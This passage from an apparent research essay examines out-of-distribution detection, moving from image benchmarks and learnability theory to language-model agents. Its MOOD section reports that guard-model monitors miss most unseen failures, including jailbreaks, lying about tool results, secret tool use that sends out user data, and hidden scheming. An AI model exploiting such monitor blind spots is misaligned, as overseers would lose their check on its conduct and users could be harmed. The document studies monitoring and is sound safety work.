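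Li and colleagues found similar trouble in text, which is closer to what most agents process. Their language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was right on 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs. On pairs written about image captions, the four logit-based scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% as familiar, which is what guessing would give. This counts only partly against the scores, because the caption pairs pose the same task with the same three answers, so a model that handles them correctly has little to flag. But the scores also accepted between 82.6% and 88.4% of the material in a second test, which was adapted from question answering, a different task.

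### Attempted repairs and the case for pretraining

An obvious fix is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "anything else" class. The network then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but it failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

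Training a network to be uncertain about a large set of outliers improved detection on most tests of new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten points on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. An agent with the same fault would hesitate in conditions it could have handled.

A third approach measures the uncertainty that comes from limited data, for example by training several networks and checking where they disagree. Their disagreement shrinks as the familiar data grow and would vanish with unlimited data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

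Pretraining is the most promising fix. Li and colleagues call extensive pretraining over many classes a useful intervention that generally improves results across detectors. Their comparison of 54 networks also shows the effect of earlier exposure. The best results on ImageNet-OOD came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of its pictures. Networks that lacked this pretraining but had nearly the same accuracy on familiar classes scored much lower.

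The argument supports a weaker conclusion than its title suggests. An indirect measurement can still be useful, as when a smoke alarm detects fires by responding to particles in the air. A best-case error of 5% doesn't make a detector worthless either. But the 96% that Fort and colleagues reported is for one network and one pair of image collections. It doesn't show whether the next kind of novelty will depend on features that the network never learned or that the scoring rule masks.

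### What benchmarks reward

A detector's score depends as much on the choice of unfamiliar pictures as on the detector itself. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, point out that every image collection has quirks from how people gathered it, such as typical framing, resolution or compression. If the familiar and unfamiliar pictures come from different collections, a detector can score well by picking up these quirks. Ahmed and Courville report that very trivial baselines did reasonably well on the benchmarks then in use, and they suggest that scores may have risen over the years partly because detectors got better at recognizing such quirks.

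They also argue that what should count as novel depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is anomalous for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognizes objects should simply report a bed.

Their alternative test removes the quirks by holding out one class at a time. For CIFAR-10, they train a classifier on nine classes and check whether it flags the tenth, which comes from the same collection. They measure average precision, the share of flagged images that belong to the held-out class, averaged over thresholds. Flagging images at random would score about 10%, because one test image in ten is from the held-out class. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), reports an average precision of 34.9% for the maximum softmax probability, even though the classifiers were 96% accurate on the nine classes they were trained on. The score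 was 49.1% with deer held out but only 14.1% with automobiles, presumably because the network could confuse automobiles with trucks.

Those networks had no broad pretraining, and a modern one would very likely do better. The experiment also complicates the link between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues reported. Also training the network to predict how far a picture had been rotated improved both accuracy and average precision. Covering part of each training picture raised accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3%, while average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. That drop is within the variation between runs, so it is safest to conclude only that this gain in accuracy brought no gain in detection.

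Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, looked for the same weakness at a larger scale. They wanted unfamiliar pictures that differ from those in ImageNet's thousand classes almost only in content. They started from ImageNet-21k, whose pictures were collected in the same way, and removed the thousand familiar classes along with every broader or narrower category related to them. They also removed all living things because the category tree is unreliable there and doesn't record, for instance, that cattle are herbivores. Some of the remaining classes had new names but looked like familiar ones. Photographs labeled "basin" can be indistinguishable from ImageNet's "lakeside", and a viola looks like a violin unless the two are side by side. After 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and six more of checking pictures, 31,807 pictures from 637 classes remained.

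Yang and colleagues then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors. The first two columns show how well the detectors separate new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the third column, the familiar group consists of sketches of familiar objects, so a detector of new classes should still score above 50%. In the last column, the detectors should flag both new classes and familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

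| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | New classes against familiar sketches | Errors and new classes, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 84.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% | 81.0% |
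| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% | 65.9% |

On OpenImage-O, an older collection from a different source, ASH-B beat the 2016 softmax score by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD that lead disappeared, and no detector beat softmax by as much as one point. The third column helps explain why. Every detector usually gave a higher novelty score to a sketch of a familiar object than to an ordinary photograph of a new one, and the newer detectors did so more often than softmax. They were responding mainly to appearance. Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich had a similar effect. The classifier still identified the ostrich correctly with 98% confidence, but ViM, which had rated the original photograph more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, rated the zoomed-in version more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

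Yang and colleagues also tested detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained on any data, so no image is more novel to them than another, and a sound detector should score about 50% on any dataset. The detectors still flagged blurred pictures and accepted noisy ones. Their scores stayed near 50% only on ImageNet-OOD.

The last column matters most for safety, since a user usually wants to know when the system is about to be wrong, whatever the reason. In that column, the softmax score beat all eight newer detectors, both on ImageNet-OOD and on the other four comparisons that Yang and colleagues ran. They examined the largest logit in detail and found that it ranked the new classes almost exactly as softmax did. Its small advantage over softmax in the second column came from giving lower novelty scores to familiar pictures that the classifier had got wrong,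 which made it worse at catching those mistakes.

The gains from pretraining still stand. The 13 networks had learned only from ImageNet's thousand classes, so the study shows that newer scoring rules added little to a fixed network, which fits the earlier finding that the big improvements came from the network. The study does weaken the premise, because part of a high score on many older benchmarks comes from a difference in style. Faulty benchmarks can also lower scores. *In or Out?* found that in some popular ImageNet test sets, more than half of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures contained familiar objects, so detectors lost points for correctly accepting those pictures.

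### When novelty is rare

Benchmarks contain many unfamiliar inputs, and a working system may encounter very few. AUROC doesn't change with the proportion, because it always compares one familiar input with one unfamiliar one. Ahmed and Courville therefore reject it for rare events as too optimistic and recommend precision. If a share π of inputs is novel, and a detector catches a share t of the novel inputs and wrongly flags a share f of the familiar ones, then

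precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an agent takes one million steps, of which 100 are novel in a way that matters. Suppose also that its detector has a 5% false-alarm rate, as the usual threshold implies, and misses 60% of novel steps, a little better than the softmax average above. The detector would raise 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 false alarms and catch 0.4 × 100 = 40 novel steps. Only about one alarm in 1,250 would be correct, and the other 60 novel steps would raise no alarm.

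The same detector would look respectable on a benchmark. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures as the familiar group and ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar one, it would raise 2,500 false alarms and about 12,700 correct ones at these error rates, so roughly 84% of its alarms would be correct.

Catching more of the novel steps hardly increases the share of alarms that are real. A detector that missed none would still produce only 100 real alarms among about 50,000. If it caught 40, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.004%, or one familiar step in 25,000, for half of its alarms to be real. A test with 50,000 familiar pictures can barely measure such a low rate, because it would amount to only two false alarms.

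An operator can raise the share of alarms that are real by running the detector only on irreversible steps. If 1,000 of the million steps are irreversible and ten of those are novel, the detector raises about 50 false alarms and four real ones, few enough for a person to check. But it would still miss the other six novel steps, and someone would first have to identify correctly which steps were irreversible. In the PocketOS incident, the agent had guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

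### Why familiar data are not enough

One way to avoid the narrow features of classifiers is to model the familiar data directly and flag whatever the model rates as improbable. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to explain why even a perfect model would fall short. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve shifted to mean 2. A perfect model of the familiar data rates an input as less probable the further it lies from 0 in either direction, and scoring novelty this way gives an AUROC of about 86%. A cruder rule that treats larger numbers as more novel gets 92%. If the unfamiliar inputs had mean −2 instead, the crude rule would drop to 8%, while the perfect model would stay at 86%. The best rule depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which can't be determined from the training data.

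Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, work out when a learner can succeed in spite of this. The learner gets n labeled examples from the familiar distribution and no unfamiliar ones. It produces a rule h that gives each input either one of the K familiar labels or an extra label meaning "unfamiliar". At test time a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the learner doesn't know α. The risk of the rule, meaning its average loss, is

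R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is its risk on familiar inputs and R_out its risk on unfamiliar ones. A pair of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar, is called a domain. Detection is learnable for a set of domains if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk as n grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. Ordinary classification can meet a standard like this without any assumptions about the data distribution, provided the set of candidate rules isn't too rich. Detection can't.

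Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires a linear condition. For every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

where each minimum is taken over all the rules available to the learner. In words, a single rule must come as close as possible to the lowest risk on both groups at once. The reason is that α leaves no trace in the training data. The learner has to commit to the same rule whether unfamiliar inputs turn out to be almost absent or almost everything, so that rule has to be good at both extremes.

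The condition fails when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap. Suppose there is one familiar class, and one particular input x makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while all other inputs are unambiguous. Accepting everything gives zero risk on the familiar group, and flagging everything gives zero risk on the unfamiliar group, so the right-hand side of the equation is 0. But any rule has to either accept x or flag it:

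| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Risk if the rule accepts x | Risk if the rule flags x |
|---|---|---|
| α = 10% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| α = 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |

It is better to accept x in the first case and to flag it in the second. The training data are the same in both cases, so either choice will be wrong in one of them, and more data will not help. Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn detection over the set of all domains, except in the trivial case where all the available rules flag the same inputs. They prove a similar result for AUROC.

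### When detection is learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap, whatever rules the learner may use. Suppose a million training inputs are spread evenly along a line. They could come from a familiar distribution that fills the whole stretch, or from one made up of a vast number of isolated points, with unfamiliar inputs in the gaps. A rule should accept inputs in the gaps in the first case and flag them in the second. More data would narrow the gaps between training inputs without removing the ambiguity.

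Garov and Chaudhuri show that for any learning rule and any share α of unfamiliar inputs, there are domains where the expected error is at least about α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that minimum is about 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

Both papers also identify assumptions that make detection learnable. For detectors built on ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that separate distributions are enough if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network must also be large enough. Digital pictures meet the finiteness condition, but the guarantee has little practical value because 3,072 color values with 256 levels each allow about 10^7398 different CIFAR pictures. If the number of possible familiar distributions is finite and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one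 rule can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them.

A more useful assumption is that every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The learner can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This never misses an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Fang and colleagues identify this case with far-OOD detection. Near-OOD tasks may involve overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and they describe whether near-OOD detection is feasible as an open question.

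How many examples the learner needs depends on the size of the familiar region. On a line with τ = 1, a region 10 units long needs a handful of well-placed examples, while one 10 million units long needs millions. If the length could be anything, no fixed number is enough for every case, and under the strict definition detection is not learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri call that definition uniform learnability and add a weaker, non-uniform one. The algorithm must still stop and deliver a rule with the promised accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the distribution it faces, with no limit set in advance. Several negative results then become positive:

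| Assumption about the two distributions | Learnable with no limit set in advance | Learnable with a fixed number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least τ | Yes | Only with a further assumption, such as a familiar region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | Only with a further assumption, such as a familiar region of limited size |
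| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if the region's size is limited |

Smoothness helps because a density that can't change abruptly can't be high next to a region where it is zero, so little probability lies near the border between the two groups. Convexity means that anything between two familiar inputs is also familiar, so the learner can safely accept everything its examples enclose. The smoothness result is encouraging because it allows some near-OOD detection without requiring a gap. It also shows that the theory is compatible with detectors' success in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, and because the theorems concern the worst case in a set of domains, while benchmarks may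 be closer to an average case.

### Assumptions that an open-ended setting may break

Image researchers work to make some of these properties hold. They remove pictures that could belong to both groups, which reduces the overlap that makes detection unlearnable. Pairing pictures of animals with pictures of house numbers puts something like a gap between the groups. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits the size of the familiar region. The familiar distribution is a fixed collection from which anyone can draw thousands of examples.

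An agent's developers can't count on the conditions that image benchmarks provide. Nobody removes ambiguous inputs before the agent sees them. The familiar region may also keep growing as users connect new tools and assign new tasks. Even non-uniform learnability then offers little, because it assumes that the algorithm can keep drawing examples from a stable distribution until it has enough. For the guarantees to hold, the learner must also be given certain numbers in advance, such as the width τ of the gap. A researcher can estimate τ by comparing two image collections, but developers have no collection of unforeseen situations to compare with the familiar ones.

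Overlap is probably the most serious of these problems. A delete command with valid credentials can be routine in one account and disastrous in another. If the agent has read exactly the same things in both cases, they are a single input, like x in the example above, and better features cannot separate them. But the theorem applies to a learner that must judge each input as it arrives. An agent can often get another input first, for example by looking up what an access token controls, and the answer may differ between the two accounts.

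## Novelty for a system with open-ended inputs and no class list

An agent built on a language model has no list of classes, which casts doubt on the second premise of the inference to agents, that "unfamiliar" means the same kind of thing for an agent as for an image classifier. The agent reads instructions, files, web pages and error messages on any subject, and it responds with actions. It also learned in several stages from very different data, so an input can resemble the data from one stage but not the data from another.

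### Three reference distributions

One standard for novelty is the pretraining data, the enormous body of text and code from which the model learned language and general knowledge. Another is the post-training data, the much smaller set of examples and graded attempts that later shaped its behavior. A third is the set of situations in which developers tested the agent before releasing it.

A situation is often novel by one of these standards and familiar by another. An incident like the one at PocketOS resembles plenty of pretraining text, but the same situation may never have come up in post-training, and testers may never have given the agent a token that reached live data. Testers might also invent a company, with made-up employees and files, and watch the agent work there. The company is absent from the pretraining data, yet the developers know the agent's behavior there better than anywhere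 else. A question about a song released last week also concerns something absent from pretraining, but the request is routine by the standard of post-training.

These standards are easy to confuse. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines them in one definition, which requires a model to identify inputs, tasks or scenarios far from its "training distribution or expected operational domain". A request for a sonnet is outside the expected domain of an airline's booking agent, but the agent's training data contains many sonnets.

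Tests matter most for deciding how far to trust an agent, because they are the developers' direct evidence of how it behaves. But the agent has little basis for comparing its situation with those tests. A final round of testing usually leaves the model unchanged, so its weights contain no record of what the testers tried. An agent might notice that a situation is unusual compared with what it learned, but it can't tell that nobody tested it there unless someone gives it that information.

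### Novelty relative to an agent and a task

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, offer a definition that doesn't need a class list. The agent never has direct access to the state of the world, w. It receives an observation P(w), which may leave out most of w, and then chooses an action. Its experience E is the set of all world states it has been through, including those it no longer remembers. A new world state w′ is a world novelty for the agent if

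min over w in E of D(w, w′) > δ

where D measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and δ is the largest difference that the task can tolerate. Two states that differ only in irrelevant ways have a D of zero, so the same change can be novel for one task and not for another.

The definition has a counterpart for observations, which compares only what reaches the agent. Boult and colleagues also ask whether the agent treats the input as novel. Mismatches among these three assessments indicate specific kinds of problems. A novelty is imperceptible if the world has changed but the observations look normal, and ignored if the agent doesn't treat it as new. For example, if a token gives more access than expected, the novelty is imperceptible until the agent reads something that reveals what the token controls. If the agent has read the documentation and carries on as usual,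 the novelty is ignored.

Ignoring a novelty can be harmless. Boult and colleagues measure harm by regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. In their example, CartPole, a controller pushes a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It chooses each push by simulating both options and comparing the results. When they changed gravity or the pole's length within reasonable limits, the controller balanced the pole just as well, even though its simulations still used the old values. A steady sideways force on the cart changed which push was best, so the controller performed worse.

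A test modeled on the image benchmarks would penalize the controller equally for missing either change, but an agent's operator would want an alarm only for the sideways force. Regret can't trigger that alarm, because it is known only after the action, and computing it exactly requires full knowledge of the world. The framework is therefore more useful for designing and scoring experiments than for warning an agent in time.

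### When training leaves the right action open

A situation can be unfamiliar in at least three ways. It may be statistically rare, meaning that inputs like it have low probability under the reference distribution. It may be of a new kind, with objects or events that the system has never dealt with. Or the system's training may not determine the right action, because several incompatible actions fit everything the system has learned.

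Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* illustrates the last of these with a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients. If a vase appears on the counter, breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and all three possibilities fit the robot's training equally well. More skill at making coffee wouldn't show which is true. By contrast, a harmless request in a language that was rare in training, such as a Swahili speaker asking an assistant for a knock-knock joke, uses unusual words but calls for the same response as it would in English.

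| Situation | Rare in training | New kind of situation | Right action undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the coffee robot's counter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mug in a color the robot has never encountered | Yes | No | No |
| A request for a joke in Swahili | Yes | No | No |
| A tank of a known type in unusual light | Only the combination | No | Possibly |

A good detector of rare inputs would flag the mug, the joke and the vase, but only the vase gives the system a reason to stop. The tank in the last row is harder for such a detector to flag. It comes from a story that *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells as a parable. The US Army trains a network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. Every Soviet tank was photographed in sunshine and every American tank under clouds, so the network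 has learned to measure brightness. An American tank on a sunny day combines two features that were each common in training, but the training pictures don't show whether the label should depend on tank type or brightness.

Taylor and colleagues call the task of noticing such cases inductive ambiguity identification, a term from a 2014 report by Soares and Fallenstein. The system should detect when its training data leave the answer badly underdetermined, and consult a person only when necessary. They regard this as essentially the same technical challenge as robustness to changed conditions, which Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) gives a simpler example. A classifier that has learned "cat" from pictures of house cats and dogs cannot infer whether a wild cat counts.

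One approach, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, checks whether hypotheses make different predictions instead of measuring rarity. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data. It answers when their predictions match closely enough, and otherwise outputs a symbol meaning "ambiguous" and gets the label from a person. In the tank case, one hypothesis is that type decides the label and another is that brightness does. They predict different labels for the sunny American tank, so the learner asks, and the reply eliminates one of them. If there are N hypotheses that each make definite predictions, and the labels are reliable, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions, because every reply rules out at least one hypothesis. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the learner never gives a wrong answer.

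This guarantee holds for inputs in any order, however much they differ from the training data. It avoids the impossibility results for OOD detection because the learner may ask questions and is given a set of hypotheses that includes the true one. Taylor and colleagues consider the assumption that the set includes the true hypothesis far too strong for complex systems. Efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and a version that works when the true hypothesis is missing may need exponentially many labels. A richer set is more likely to include the true hypothesis, but some of its hypotheses will disagree about almost any new input, so the learner would never stop asking questions.

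An agent can ask fewer questions by asking only when the disagreement affects what it should do. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) applies this rule to search queries, counting a query as ambiguous only if its possible readings lead to incompatible answers. By the same rule, Plaut's robot doesn't need to ask what the vase is worth if it can reach around the vase. An agent can also safely look up what a token controls without asking, because doing so is acceptable under every hypothesis about what the user wants.

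Broad pretraining also resolves some of the ambiguity. The robot in the example has learned only to make coffee, while a language model was trained on a great deal of text about people upset over broken vases, so the vase is much less ambiguous to it. But the model can't infer from general knowledge that this household has already put this vase out for the trash.

### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

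Plaut remarks that researchers have studied how to detect distribution shift less in agents than in image classification. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, the closest counterpart to the image benchmarks for language models. MOOD tests monitors, separate programs that read an assistant's conversations and flag misbehavior. The usual monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe.

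Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of misbehavior that it is hard to find one missing from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe and 533,620 general instruction-following examples, leaving out seven kinds of failure. They checked the exclusion by having another language model look for the defining feature of each failure. It found the feature in at least 92.8% of the sampled test conversations and no more than 7.8% of the sampled training ones, and most of the training matches were the checker's mistakes.

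The seven failures were:

- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request and the assistant complies
- lying about tools, for example by announcing success after a function has returned an error
- secret use of tools, such as emailing a user's data to a stranger
- code with security holes
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning contains a hidden plan to harm the user
- extreme flattery
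- controlling advice that subtly steers the user into harm

Feng and colleagues then tried four OOD detectors. The first was an ensemble of five guard models, which should disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The second used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The third was the Mahalanobis distance, computed this time from the guard model's internal activations. For the fourth, they asked a model trained to follow instructions how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. They added each of the last three scores to the guard model's own score, choosing the weight without using any of the seven failures.

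Every monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table shows the share of each type of failure caught at that threshold by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters.

| Unseen failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
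| Secret use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on, but its recall was about two-thirds lower on unfamiliar kinds. The detectors recovered a small part of that loss. Feng and colleagues report an overall average across eight sets, one of which contains the familiar kinds. By that measure, the two detectors together raised recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. The Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 44.8%, perplexity alone to 43.1% and the certainty question to 41.2%. The ensemble lowered it to 37.1% because its five members nearly always agreed. Letting the guard model flag 2% of safe conversations instead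 of 1% raised the overall average to 44.1% without any detector.

The failures that most resemble an agent's mistakes were the hardest to catch. Guard models had learned from conversations in which functions always worked, and treated function calls as safe. Perplexity helped little with these cases because a lie about a failed call is only a few words long and barely changes the average over the whole conversation. The Mahalanobis distance had a problem that Li and colleagues described for images, which is that a model can lose distinctions its training never required. Feng and colleagues found that the guard model's activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe, and the distance helped most with failures whose activations fell away from that line.

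Larger models did better overall. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the guard model's overall average rose from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both detectors raised these figures to 36.7% and 43.5%, so the small model with detectors matched a guard model about 20 times its size without them. In the Gemma family, the overall average with both detectors rose from 34.8% to 45.7%, then fell to 40.8% in the largest model, which Feng and colleagues suspect they trained with unsuitable settings. Larger models did no better on the agent-like failures, and even the largest Qwen monitor, with both detectors, caught less than 1% of each type.

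More varied training considerably improved detection of some of the failures. When Feng and colleagues trained the Gemma 9B guard model on six of the failures and tested it on the seventh, it caught 40.7% of the secret tool use and 81.6% of the scheming. Part of this improvement came from training on related failures, since lying about tools is related to using them secretly. The model caught only 1.9% of the insecure code, which was not closely related to any of the other six failures.

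The detectors also flagged harmless inputs. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and the guard model flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. As with the joke in the rare language, the detector responded to rarity even though the right action was clear. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's familiar data cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing its recall on the failures. This fix is easy, but an operator can make it only after discovering which harmless inputs set off the alarm.

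MOOD follows the method of the image work most closely. It applies the distance measure that gave Fort and colleagues their 96% to a pretrained transformer, with the unfamiliar kinds deliberately held out. Its recall figures can't be compared directly with AUROCs, but features from broad pretraining helped far less in this test than they did for images. When Feng and colleagues computed the distance from the pretrained model's activations instead of the guard model's, the overall average recall was at most 40.0%, compared with 38.8% for the guard model alone.

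Even the best average in the table, 39.2%, is a poor estimate of what an agent would notice, because the benchmark also differs from an agent's task. An agent has to recognize an unusual situation before it acts, but the monitor reads a finished conversation and judges misbehavior that has already happened. In three of the seven sets, the user's request is ordinary and only the assistant's reply is strange. Feng and colleagues also define unfamiliar failures relative to post-training, arguing that models learn which behavior is acceptable mainly at that stage. They acknowledge that the pretraining data may well include examples of these failures, so the benchmark can't show what would happen in a situation that is new relative to pretraining as well.

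### Whether models register what they don't know

A monitor observes a model from outside, but there is also evidence that language models have internal signals of unfamiliarity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them. They then examined the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation using a few components out of many thousands. Some components were active almost only on names the model knew, and others almost only on names it didn't know. One component for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

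These components affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component in the smallest model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. They could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the component sharply reduced the model's refusals, and strengthening the "known" component led it to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

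The autoencoders were trained on a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet the components they found controlled refusals in the later chat version. Apparently, the model learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones in pretraining, and post-training connected that ability to refusal. This is some of the best evidence for the weak claim, because it shows in a language model what the image results only suggest. However, Ferrando and colleagues caution that the mechanism may be specific to recalling facts, and a component that responds to a strange name might not respond to a strange situation made up of familiar names. A separate component that tracked uncertainty distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 73.2%.

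Having the signal doesn't ensure that the model uses it well. Researchers study this through abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer when none is justified. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to abstention. Training models to reason at length before answering reduced it by 24% on average, and some of those models expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but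 don't state this in their answers.

A finding by Kirichenko and colleagues seriously complicates the idea that models get better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs as their general ability improves. More accurate models abstained more often on math problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since their training. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones behave differently. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct answer among the options and then with a wrong answer in its place. ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time in the first case and 11.1 percentage points more in the second, the largest increase of the eight. Claude Fable 5.1 had the next largest, at 10.8 points, and the average was about five.

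Astra abstains often, but not much more often when the answer is missing than when it is on the list. If abstaining counts as a yes-or-no novelty detector, its AUROC is the average of 37.0% (answering when the answer was there) and 74.1% (abstaining when it wasn't), or about 56%. This measure is a little harsh, since a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain even when the answer is on the list. Even so, a high rate of abstention is weak evidence that a model can recognize when something is missing.

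Models are much better at abstaining when they can search for an answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions that can be answered only from pages published after the models' training. The table shows how often some of the tested models correctly abstained on these questions. In the last two columns, the models could search a collection of documents that lacked the answer.

| Model | No search | One search | Repeated searches |
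|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 77.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 6.7% | 73.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |

Without search, 32.4% of responses across all the models tested denied the premise of the question, which suggests that the models noticed something unfamiliar and took it for something false. The low abstention rates in that setting therefore don't mean that the models made up answers to all the other questions. A single search made abstention far more common, presumably because a model can check a document for an answer more easily than it can check its own memory.

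Repeated searching then made abstention less common again in every row, possibly because a model that keeps searching collects more passages that seem relevant, until an answer appears better supported than it is. If so, the model's own searches changed the evidence it was judging.

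## Distribution shift caused by the system's own actions

The third premise of the inference from image benchmarks to agents is that the situations a system encounters do not depend on what it does. This holds in the standard image tests but is false for agents, because their actions change the environment. For example, a model that searches again after a failed search has helped choose its own next input. How much this matters depends on how far an agent's errors can take it from familiar conditions and whether a detector would flag the change in time.

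### How small errors compound

Suppose a program learns to drive by copying a careful human driver. The human stays near the center of the lane, so almost every picture in the training data shows the road from there. The program copies well but not perfectly, and at some point it drifts a little to the right. It now has a view of the road that the human rarely had, so it is more likely to steer badly. Steering badly takes it further from the center, to views that are absent from its training data. The program's own mistakes have produced these out-of-distribution inputs, even though the car and the road have not changed.

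Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this loop can be. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the learner's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If the learner's error rate is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps, its cost can exceed the expert's by as much as 10. If each mistake added at most 1 to the cost and had no effect on later steps, the excess would be at most the error rate times the number of steps, or 0.1.

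The square appears because there are T chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. In a bad case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake, and every step from then on adds a loss of 1. On average, about half of the 100 steps remain after the mistake, so the expected excess loss is roughly 0.001 × 100 × 50 = 5. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the excess loss.

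A learner's error rate on a fixed set of test inputs measures its skill in the situations the expert encountered. Even an excellent rate, such as one in a thousand, can't be relied on to predict how the learner will perform once it leaves those situations.

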